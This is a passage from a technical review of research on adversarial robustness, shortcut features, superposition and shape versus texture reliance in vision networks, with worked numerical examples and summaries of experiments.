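where σ is the model's typical error without an attack, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ about 0.36. Under an ℓ2 attack, ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights. Under an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of their absolute values. Adversarial training therefore accepts a somewhat larger ordinary error in return for smaller weights.

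Suppose the object in a picture gives the correct answer exactly and has variance 1. The background gives the same value plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the average squared error with and without an attack of size 0.5. In the last row, the background has three times the range, so a weight of one third is enough.

| Rule | No attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
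| Object alone, weight 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Object and background, weight ½ each | 0.0025 | 0.156 | 0.292 |
| Background alone at three times the scale, weight ⅓ | 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Without an attack, putting all the weight on the object is best. Sharing the weight between the object and the background reduces the error under an ℓ2 attack, because two weights of ½ have a combined length of 0.71. It doesn't help under an ℓ∞ attack, because the two weights still add up to 1. But if the background has a larger scale, giving it weight helps under either attack.

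If the background becomes independent of the object but varies as much as before, the ordinary error of the rule that splits its weight between the two rises from 0.0025 to about 0.50. The rule that uses only the object still makes no errors. The first rule is robust to the attack it was trained against partly because it uses the background, a feature that can stop predicting the object in a new setting.

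Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image networks. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, using five attack sizes for each combination. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds measures how much a network relies on the background. This drop was larger than in standard networks for nine of the ten ℓ2 models, but for only five of the ten ℓ∞ models. In the most affected ResNet-50, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% after standard training.

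Similarly, on Waterbirds, all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy than standard networks did when the background did not match the bird. The side effect is therefore consistent for ℓ2 training but uncertain for ℓ∞ training, which fits the linear analysis.

Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on ordinary photographs, which could explain part of the larger losses. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each network's accuracy in a new setting by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This ratio was about the same for all networks on images with noise or blur, but it was lower for adversarially trained networks on photographs of objects in unusual places and positions in people's homes. This supports their explanation, because the home photographs break the link between object and background, while noise and blur preserve it. However, the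 home photographs also show objects from unusual angles, so backgrounds may not account for the whole difference.

They also showed that a shortcut can have the opposite effect and make a network more robust to small perturbations. They gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint and varied how well it predicted the class. ResNet-18 networks trained in the standard way were more accurate under attack when the tint was a better predictor, so some shortcuts are harder to attack than the features they replace. This held as long as the tint stayed predictive in the test images.

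### Augmentation, generative training and the order of the data

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, for example with random crops or changed colours. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) compared how augmentation, architecture and training objective affect texture bias, the tendency to classify objects by surface pattern instead of shape. Architecture and training objective had small effects, and augmentation had a much larger one. With less severe crops and added colour distortion, noise and blur, networks classified by shape most of the time when shape and texture conflicted.

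A severe crop often removes an object's outline but keeps its texture, and blur does roughly the opposite. Augmentation therefore changes which features are available and predictive in the training images, as well as what the network learns from them. Its large effect suggests that texture bias is not built into convolutional networks.

Another option is to change what the network predicts. A standard classifier estimates the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier models the images of each class and picks the class under which the given image is most probable. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) found that generative classifiers did better than standard ones on five distribution-shift benchmarks. Gradient starvation should affect them less, because a generative model has to account for the whole image and so keeps learning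 features other than the shortcut. However, it also learns the shortcut and can use it to classify.

The order of the training data may matter too. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) changed the sharpness, contrast and colour of images during training to imitate how human vision develops from infancy. The resulting networks relied more on shape and were more robust to distortions and attacks. Blurring and reducing colour can also act as ordinary augmentation, so these gains may not come from the order alone. The generative and developmental results each come mainly from one study.

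*Sometimes less is more* tested the effect of changing the order of training examples without altering the examples themselves. A transformer learning a parity from 80,000 examples trained first on a tenth of them, then on the full set. The best of the three schedules tested used the small set for 90% of training. Repeating a small set seems to help the transformer find the relevant bits quickly, and the full set then gives it the variety it needs to generalise.

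## Measurements inside networks, during and after training

The experiments described so far mostly tested networks' answers at the end of training. Those answers don't show when a network learned a feature, or whether it still encodes a feature that it doesn't use. To find out, researchers compare networks at different stages of training and examine their activations. In this section, "robust" means robust to small perturbations, except in the part on last-layer retraining, where it means robust to a change of setting.

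### Simple rules first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for during training. They used two-way tasks, such as telling the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. Comparing accuracies would not be enough, because two classifiers can each be right on 80% of images without being right on the same ones. They therefore used mutual information, the number of bits that a classifier's answer gives about the label. If F is the network's answer, L the linear classifier's answer and Y the label, the share of the network's success that the linear classifier explains is

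(I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)) / I(F; Y),

where I(F; Y | L) is the information that F adds for someone who already knows L. If the two classifiers always agree, the share is 1. If each is right on 80% of examples and they make their mistakes independently, it is about 0.34.

When the network first did as well as the linear classifier on the CIFAR-10 task, the share that the linear classifier explained was 0.80. A random classifier with the same amount of information about the label would have explained only 0.31. Part of this gap arises because, for this task, Nakkiran and colleagues chose the linear classifier that best matched the network. Even so, finding any linear classifier that matched it so well is notable. As training continued, the network became more accurate, but the amount the linear classifier explained stayed roughly level. The network seems to have added to its early rule without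 discarding it.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, asked which properties of the data a network uses at each stage of training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and, from the same starting weights, on three imitations of that dataset. The crudest imitation drew its images from normal distributions with the same mean and covariance as each class. The other two used image generators of increasing quality. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate on real test images as the network trained on CIFAR-10. The networks trained on the better imitations matched that network's accuracy for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Early in training, the mean and covariance of each class were enough to explain the network's accuracy, and finer structure mattered only later.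 Vision transformers and networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the same pattern.

A single neuron also went through these stages, although its decision boundary is always straight. Its weights first pointed along the difference between the class means. They then came to depend on the inputs' variances and covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics.

### From a robust rule to a fragile one

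A simple rule need not be robust. All the rules in the first section's worked example are linear, and some fail almost completely under attack. But the order that Refinetti and colleagues describe matters in that example. Feature A has a mean of 1 in the direction of the label and noise of 1, and feature B has a mean of 0.1 and noise of 0.05. A rule based on the difference between the class means weights A and B in the ratio 1 to 0.1 and is robust. Taking the variances into account changes the ratio to 1 to 40, which makes the rule fragile.

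The table shows a linear classifier's progress between these two points. The classifier starts with weights of zero and learns by gradient descent on the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1 and unlimited data.

| Training steps | Weight on B if A's weight is 1 | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack of size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.3 | 84.8% | 79.4% |
| 250 | 2.6 | 89.4% | 75.7% |
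| 2,500 | 26 | 98.6% | 16.5% |
| No limit | 40 | 98.7% | 9.0% |

The classifier learns A within a few steps, then learns to use B over thousands of steps. Its accuracy on ordinary data rises throughout, while its accuracy under attack falls.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, found the same order in a mathematical description of very wide networks. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on one input x′ changes the network's output on another input x:

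Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. In a very wide network with a small learning rate, the kernel barely changes during training. The network's output then splits into components, one for each eigenvector of the kernel on the training set. The error in a component with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt) after time t, where η is the learning rate, so the network fits the components with large eigenvalues first. For a linear classifier, the kernel is just the inner product of x and x′. In the example above, one component has an eigenvalue about 270 times as large as the other's, and it consists almost entirely of A.

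Tsilivis and Kempe treated each component of a kernel as a feature and measured how accurately it classified new images by itself, with and without an attack. They tested several fully connected and convolutional kernels on handwritten digits and on cars and planes from CIFAR-10. The components with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Among the top five for the cars and planes, one seemed to capture the dominant colour and another the horizontal edges. Other components predicted the label well but were useless under attack, and these looked like noise to people.

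Attacks computed from the kernel require only the architecture and the training data, not the trained network. These attacks eventually reduced the accuracy of wide networks to zero, just as attacks computed from the networks themselves did. So for networks that train in this way, the fragile directions do not depend on the random starting weights. However, most networks in use change their kernel considerably during training and may learn features that this analysis leaves out.

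### Why robust features come early

Training may learn robust features first without favouring robustness. In the two-feature example, multiplying B by 20 gives it a mean of 2 and noise of 1. B predicts the label as well as before, but gradient descent now learns it quickly. The most accurate rule also becomes robust, with 97.9% accuracy under an attack of size 0.2. Gradient descent learns a feature quickly if its signal is large in the units of the input, and a large signal is also hard for an attacker to reverse when the attack is limited in the same units.

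A robust feature can be learned later than a less robust one if it is more complex. Shah and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns the linear feature first even when the slab feature has a much wider gap between the classes and is therefore harder to attack. This makes sense if training starts with features that are both large and simple, but is hard to explain if training prefers robust features as such. Tsilivis and Kempe similarly connect the robust components with low-frequency functions, which networks learn first according to earlier work.

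Adversarial training favours robust features, and the kernel changes accordingly. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a deep convolutional network during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It changed quickly at first, then almost stopped changing after a few passes through the data. Its 20 largest eigenvalues also made up a much larger share of the eigenvalue total than after standard training. Adversarial training therefore seems both to change the leading features and to give them more influence over the network's answer.

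### Encoded but little used

A network may still encode the intended feature when its answers follow a shortcut. Researchers test this with last-layer retraining, which has four steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Collect examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label, such as equal numbers of each bird type on water and on land.
4. Fit a new last layer to the frozen activations for these examples, and measure its accuracy on each group.

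The new layer can only reweight what the earlier layers already compute. If it classifies waterbirds on land correctly, the frozen activations must contain information about the bird.

A simplified case shows how such a network could have ignored the bird. Suppose the activations contain a bird signal, equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and a noiseless background signal that matches the label 95% of the time. If the two classes are equally common, the most accurate last layer gives the bird signal a weight of 2 and the background signal a weight of about 2.9. This layer classifies 96% of the training images correctly, but only about 32% of those with a mismatched background. A last layer fitted to data in which the background matches the label half the time gives the background no weight and classifies 84% of images correctly, whatever the background.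 The earlier layers are the same in both cases. Because the original last layer was the best possible one for the training data, its reliance on the background need not come from a fault in the learning procedure.

The earlier retraining results for Waterbirds and for the task with a digit above a photograph show that real networks can improve just as much. In the second task, the network that Vasudeva and colleagues trained with SGD misclassified almost every image in its worst group before retraining, yet its activations contained enough information about the photograph to classify most of them correctly.

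These results do not establish that the network learned the intended feature from the biased data. Roder and Schweighofer's Waterbirds network was pretrained, so it may already have encoded much of its information about birds. Hermann and Lampinen found that even untrained networks encode some visual features, and training can make these harder to recover. A fair test would compare the retrained network with one that kept its starting weights and had only its last layer fitted. Higher accuracy than that baseline would come from training, while lower accuracy would mean that training had suppressed the feature.

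Last-layer retraining can also fail because the earlier layers never learned the intended feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar consider it a tenuous assumption that a network learns both the intended feature and the shortcut and only weights them badly in the last layer. In their XOR task, the weights needed for the intended feature hardly grow while the shortcut dominates, so a new last layer would have little of that feature to use.

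For small perturbations, reweighting existing features seems to help less. Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the robust components of an ordinary kernel, but could not get a classifier that was both reasonably accurate and robust. This may be partly because their definition is lenient and counts a component as robust if its accuracy under attack stays clearly above zero. Robust features can also become fragile when combined, as in the clustered data of Frei and colleagues.

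### Two features in one dimension

The way a network stores its features may be a further source of fragility. Consider a layer with one dimension and two features, x₁ and x₂, each of which lies between 0 and 1 and is usually zero. The layer stores

h = x₁ − x₂

and recovers the features as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is zero, h is 0.8 and the layer recovers both values exactly. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, h is 0.3, so the layer underestimates x₁ and loses x₂ altogether. But if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in 10,000. The layer has stored twice as many features as it has dimensions, at a small average cost.

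An attacker can make the rare case happen. Suppose x₁ is 0.5 and the attacker wants to erase it. If the feature had its own dimension, this would take a change of 0.5. Here the attacker can lower x₁ by 0.25 and raise x₂ by 0.25, a change with an ℓ2 size of only 0.35. With more features per dimension, the attacker has more ways to do this. If the features spread out evenly, and we ignore the thresholds, the size of the change needed shrinks by a factor equal to the square root of the number of features per dimension. At five features per dimension, it falls from 0.5 to 0.22.

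*Toy Models of Superposition* studied a small model that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them. As the features became sparser, the model stored more of them per dimension. Its vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks, limited to a tenth of the average input size, rose more than threefold and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Unlimited data would not remove this vulnerability, because superposition, in which features share dimensions, remains the best solution for sparse inputs. The paper leaves open how far superposition explains adversarial examples in real networks, for which there are convincing theories that don't involve it.

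### Testing superposition from both directions

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with a model that stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 copies on data in which each feature was active on between 10% and 100% of inputs, and used a more standard gradient attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition. The one clear exception was a drop in vulnerability when the features formed opposite pairs like x₁ and x₂ above. They have no explanation for this drop, but it suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

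They then made the models robust by training them on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. This reduced superposition, with the models storing fewer features per dimension. In the example they examined, the average overlap between features was twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. The robust models also withstood attacks better than their remaining superposition would predict, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

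Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. Gorton and Lewis expected reconstruction to be harder when the layer has more superposition. They trained autoencoders on the activations of four ImageNet ResNet-18s, one trained in the standard way and three trained adversarially against attacks of increasing size. For a given number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks with less error.

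Gorton and Lewis say they cannot think of another explanation for this, but the account by Ilyas and colleagues suggests one. If adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, the autoencoder has fewer features to represent. The same change would then make the network robust and reduce superposition, even though superposition had not caused the fragility. Telling these explanations apart would require changing superposition directly, which Gorton and Lewis could do only in the small models.

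In the last stage of the ResNet-18, the number of active features rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 on images altered by a strong, many-step attack. We would expect this if attacks work by activating many overlapping features, but a weaker one-step attack raised the number only to 128. An autoencoder might also use more features on any unfamiliar input, so the rise under the stronger attack is suggestive but not conclusive.

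### Interference and the direction of attacks

Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which it is possible to check whether an attack has changed the correct answer. Each input contains separate pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Each class c gets a direction w_c in that layer. To move the answer from class s to class t, the most efficient attack changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

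w_i · (w_t − w_s).

Suppose three classes share two dimensions, with truck at (0, 1), car at (1, 0) and ship at (0.8, −0.6). An input has one unit of evidence for truck and none for the others, and an attacker wants the answer "car". The formula gives −1 for truck, 1 for car and 1.4 for ship, so the attacker gains more from adding evidence for ship than for car. A change of total size 0.50 is enough to make the scores for car and truck equal. The input then contains 0.75 units of evidence for truck, 0.25 for car and 0.35 for ship, so "truck" is still clearly correct. If each class had its own dimension, the attacker would need a change of 0.71, which would also make the evidence for truck and car equal.

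As this predicts, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when the layer had as many dimensions as classes. With fewer dimensions, gradient attacks closely matched the predicted direction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. That match is limited evidence for superposition, because the best attack on a linear network follows its weights whatever makes the network fragile. The disappearance of adversarial examples is stronger evidence, because it resulted from changing only the number of dimensions.

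Interference can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the pieces of evidence were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When some classes tended to appear together in pairs, 33% transferred. A stronger pattern of correlations produced nearly the same arrangement in every network, and 98% transferred. In this account, networks share weaknesses because the data determine which features overlap, while Ilyas and colleagues attribute the shared weaknesses to fragile features that are useful to all the networks.

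Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps in the last layer to predict how the scores of uninvolved classes would change, and compared this with the actual change. One attack that changed an image's classification from truck to car also raised the score for ship and lowered that for horse. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

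These correlations measure the pattern of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. Unlike in the artificial task, attacks still succeeded against the CIFAR-10 networks that had a dimension for every class, so the fragility of these networks must come at least partly from something other than a shortage of dimensions in the last layer. The cause might be superposition in earlier layers, which these measurements do not cover, or fragile features in the images.

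Stronger weight decay can also produce overlap without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions that the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, a common method of preventing overfitting, may therefore increase interference.

### Fragile patterns as parts of robust ones

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many fragile features respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features detect. For example, a network that responds strongly to whiskers, a small part of the visible cat, has a feature that predicts "cat" but that a small perturbation can imitate. By itself, the perturbation might look meaningless to a person. The accounts described so far mostly treat robust and fragile features as separate things that a network happens to combine or store together.

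To test this, they trained networks to learn mainly fragile features, using mislabelled images whose perturbations predict the label, as in the rebuilt datasets described earlier. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt to contain only the features of an adversarially trained network. If fragile and robust features were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance. The table gives their accuracy for two strengths of that adversarial training.

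| Images and training labels | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt, ε = 1/2 | Rebuilt, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random label | 46.8% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed rule | 21.9% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random label | 49.2% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, fixed rule | 38.3% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

The fixed-rule results are again the better evidence, because under a fixed rule, using robust features should push accuracy below chance. Chance is 10% for CIFAR-10 and about 11% for ImageNet-9, if its nine classes are equally common. The effect is therefore small on CIFAR-10 and larger on ImageNet-9.

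The test assumes that the rebuilt images contain no separate fragile patterns. The replication by Crawford and colleagues casts doubt on this. But they explain their results by saying that a robust network's features are partly built from fragile ones, which is close to what Springer and colleagues propose. On either interpretation, it may be impossible to remove every fragile pattern from a dataset and leave the robust ones intact.

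*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that targeted attacks made with slightly robust networks transferred well to every ordinary network tested, and much better than attacks made with ordinary networks. The paper infers that a slightly robust network shares features with every ordinary network, even though ordinary networks share few features with each other. This would make sense if each ordinary network learned different small parts of the same larger patterns.

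### Neurons with one main job

The superposition account appealed to researchers largely because some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Late in 2026, several researchers questioned how common such neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the neurons of InceptionV1, an early image network that researchers had studied closely, and blames problems with the architecture, made worse by weak tools for studying neurons. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

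Other researchers report similar results for language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize. One co-author, Lewis, had earlier written the superposition paper with Gorton. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in an eight-billion-parameter language model promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts: a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

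A network can be complex even when its individual neurons can be interpreted. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open language models needed per token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

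These findings weaken the argument that networks must use a lot of superposition because their neurons seem to respond to unrelated features. They describe how neurons behave on ordinary inputs, so they do not show that interference is harmless under attack. The neuron in the feature purification example would appear to respond to a single feature on ordinary inputs, but an attacker could still cancel that feature's effect by exploiting the neuron's many tiny weights on other features.

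Features can also overlap outside the neurons. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the language model Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions in the stream of activations that connects its layers. It uses these to score more than 128,000 possible tokens, so the directions for those tokens cannot all be orthogonal, even if each neuron represents only one feature.

The image networks that Cammarata studied could provide a better test of whether mixing concepts within neurons causes fragility. If it does, the versions with interpretable neurons should be harder to attack than the original InceptionV1, which has the same size and training data. If they are equally fragile, the cause must be either overlap between neurons or the features the networks learn from the images.

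## Tests of what trained vision networks rely on, compared with people

Two networks can classify photographs equally well even if one recognises cats by their outline and the other by their fur. People rely mostly on the outline, so researchers often test whether training teaches networks to use the same cues by checking whether the networks rely on shape or texture. In this section, "robust" describes cues that people use, whether or not those cues also survive small perturbations or a change of setting.

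Most of the networks in these tests are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring pixels, so the network combines information from distant parts of an image only in later layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, and its attention layers can combine information from any of them.

### The cue-conflict test

In an early test, reported in 2018 in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues gave VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, 40 silhouettes that each carried the surface texture of another object. The network's first answer matched the shape for only 5 of the 40. The correct shape ranked 209th on average among the network's 1,000 labels, compared with about 500th for a random ranking, so the outline had some influence.

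Geirhos and co-authors introduced the best-known test, the cue-conflict test, in 2019. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of a different one. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes a cat with the cracked grey skin of an elephant and an aeroplane outline filled with clock faces. People named the shape almost every time, while four networks classified the images by texture more often than by shape.

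The usual summary of such a test is the shape-bias score, which Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, give as

shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

The score is the percentage of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture, so a network can raise it by getting worse at recognising textures. Suppose a network gives 30 shape answers and 45 texture answers on 100 images. Its score is 30 out of 75, or 40%. If a change in training reduces the texture answers to 15 and leaves the shape answers at 30, the score rises to 67%, although the network recognises no more shapes than before.

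### What else the hybrid images contain

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue that the style-transfer images used in these tests push networks towards the texture answer. Along with an object's texture, style transfer copies its colours, some of its contours and parts of its silhouette. A network that answers "chair" when shown a boat with a chair's texture may therefore be responding to parts of the chair's shape.

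Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appears only once. A convolutional network adds up local evidence from every position, so the repeated texture produces an unusually strong signal. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

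People saw the same pictures as the networks, so the leaked colours and contours can explain the gap only if they influence networks more. The point about the background is easier to check. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, put the conflicting texture on the object alone, against a black background. A ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training then slightly favoured shape, with a shape-bias score of 56%. Their pictures also differed from the originals in other ways, being renderings of computer models in ten categories, but the result still suggests that background texture contributed to the original finding.

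### Removing one cue at a time

A cue can win a conflict because it is conspicuous, even if the network does not depend on it. Burgert and colleagues therefore measured reliance, by weakening one cue at a time and leaving the others in place as far as possible. They chose 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories and altered them in four ways:

- To weaken global shape, they cut the photograph into nine squares and shuffled them.
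- To weaken local shape, they shuffled 36 smaller squares.
- To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to shades of grey.

Twenty people took part. Each saw a given photograph only once, for a fifth of a second, either unaltered or in one of the altered versions. A flash of visual noise followed, to limit further processing. The participants then chose from an alphabetical grid of written category names, with no silhouettes that could influence their answers.

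The table gives retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals. CLIP learned from images paired with their captions.

| | Texture weakened | Colour removed | Nine squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 100% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 92% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 95% | 94% | 62% |
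| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 93% | 97% | 95% | 65% |
| MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network | 76% | 86% | 80% | 22% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 98% | 93% | 64% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 98% | 96% | 76% |

A network that relied only on texture would keep most of its accuracy when an image's squares are shuffled, because each square keeps its texture. The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when 36 squares were shuffled, but only a fifth when a filter suppressed texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts.

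The photographs were 224 pixels wide, so the larger squares were about 75 pixels wide and the smaller ones about 37. Most of what the standard ResNet-50 needs therefore seems to fit in a region a third as wide as the image, but not in one a sixth as wide. Researchers who say that networks rely on local texture may partly be referring to these same contour fragments. Both descriptions imply that the network uses small regions more than the overall form.

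The comparison between cues is less reliable than the comparison with people, because the alterations were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, shuffling 36 squares left texture untouched and reduced shape to 18% of its original level, while a filter almost identical to the one in the experiment reduced texture only to 52%. Some of the difference between 28% and 80% may reflect how much of each cue remained. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. But people saw the same altered photographs, and with 36 squares they kept 76% of their accuracy, far more than the standard ResNet-50.

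A modern training recipe closed much of that gap without changing the architecture, raising the ResNet-50 from 28% to 62%. The recipe includes stronger augmentation, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some augmentation methods resemble the shuffling, so part of the gain may come from training on similar images. Newer training did not help every design. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, both efficient convolutional networks, kept only 22% and 24%, respectively.

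### Photographs, medical images and aerial images

If networks use the cues that predict the label in their training data, the same architecture should rely on different cues when trained on images from different fields. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and high-resolution remote-sensing images, which show the ground from above. Accuracy and the number of classes varied across collections, so they rescaled the results so that 0 meant chance accuracy and 1 meant accuracy on unaltered images. With ten equally common classes, a network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% when the images are altered scores (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.5.

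The networks trained on photographs lost the most performance when shuffling broke up local shape, and little when texture or colour was removed. Removing colour substantially hurt performance on most of the medical collections, which makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue; the chest X-rays were already grey. The remote-sensing networks lost the most from texture filtering, but removing colour also hurt them considerably. Many of their classes, such as fields and residential areas, have a typical surface pattern but no typical outline.

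In the planted-feature experiments, networks relied on colour, the easiest cue, when it predicted the label perfectly. Colour is a much weaker predictor of what an object is in ordinary photographs, where networks lost nearly all their accuracy when it was the only cue left. An easy feature seems to dominate only if it also predicts well. This is a plausible explanation for the differences between fields, but it is untested because Burgert and colleagues did not measure how predictive each cue was in each collection.

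### Preference, reliance and competence

The cue-conflict test and the suppression test can give opposite answers about the same network without either being wrong. Suppose a network adds up evidence from shape and texture, and needs at least 2 units in total to recognise an object in an ordinary photograph:

| | Evidence from shape | Evidence from texture | Cue that ranks higher in a conflict | Result without texture | Result without shape |
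|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 2 | 3 | Texture | Correct | Correct |
| Network Q | 1.5 | 1 | Shape | Wrong | Wrong |

When shape and texture conflict, network P classifies images by texture, but it can use shape alone if the texture is removed. Network Q classifies by shape when the two conflict, but it also relies on texture. A cue-conflict test would therefore classify P as texture-biased and Q as shape-biased, while a suppression test would find that only Q depends on texture. Geirhos and co-authors measured preference between conflicting cues, and Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on cues, so their headline claims contradict each other less than they appear to.

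Competence is how well a network can recognise objects when a given cue is the only useful one. When images contain only two cues, as in the table, removing one tests competence with the other. Real photographs contain many more, so accuracy after removing one doesn't measure competence with any single cue. People kept 97% of their accuracy when nine squares changed places because the squares contained enough other evidence, so the result doesn't show that people can't use global shape. For the same reason, a network's high score on shuffled photographs can't establish that it recognises overall form. Testing whether it does requires images in which the local evidence is useless.

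### Recognising an arrangement of parts

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, made such images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step. Each picture consists of 16 squares that show one object in one order and a different object in another. To make a wolf that rearranges into an elephant, the procedure repeats these steps:

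1. The diffusion model estimates what noise to remove to make the current picture look more like a wolf.
2. The procedure moves the squares into the second order, and the model estimates what to remove to make that picture look more like an elephant.
3. The procedure puts the second estimate back into the first order, adds it to the first estimate, and updates the picture.

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both objects correctly. With nine categories, random guessing scores 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that responded only to the contents of the squares would put both pictures in the same category and score zero. Unlike the shape-bias score, this score can't rise just because a network has become worse at recognizing textures.

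Across 86 models, scores ranged from near zero to nearly the human level. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, the same type of transformer trained on images and text, scored 77.8%, although their ImageNet accuracies were nearly equal (76.4% and 75.0%). DINOv2, trained on images without labels, scored 61.1%. All three scores are multiples of 1/72, and nine categories form 72 ordered pairs, so the test probably has 72 items. Small differences between models would then mean little, but the 54-point gap between SigLIP and the transformer trained on labelled photographs is far too large to be chance.

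Methods that raise the shape-bias score barely affected the Configural Shape Score. Doshi and colleagues tested training on stylised images, adversarial training, and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer. Stronger adversarial training raised the shape-bias score but not the Configural Shape Score. When shape and texture conflict, adversarial training may make networks look more human mainly by removing fragile texture cues. This would fit Reznik and colleagues' finding that adversarially robust networks don't categorise images as people do. Across all the models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

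The pictures look like paintings on a grey background, which might favour models trained on a wide range of images. A network trained only on photographs could fail because the style is unfamiliar. Networks trained on stylised, painting-like images still gained little, which is some evidence against this explanation.

Doshi and colleagues also tested whether high scores depend on combining distant parts of the image. At selected layers of DINOv2, they limited each patch's attention to patches no more than one or two away. The score fell sharply, and it fell most when they limited the middle layers. When they instead blocked attention to nearby patches, the score hardly changed. Allowing attention only to nearby patches had less effect on the transformer that scored 23.6%, as one would expect if it made little use of relations between distant patches.

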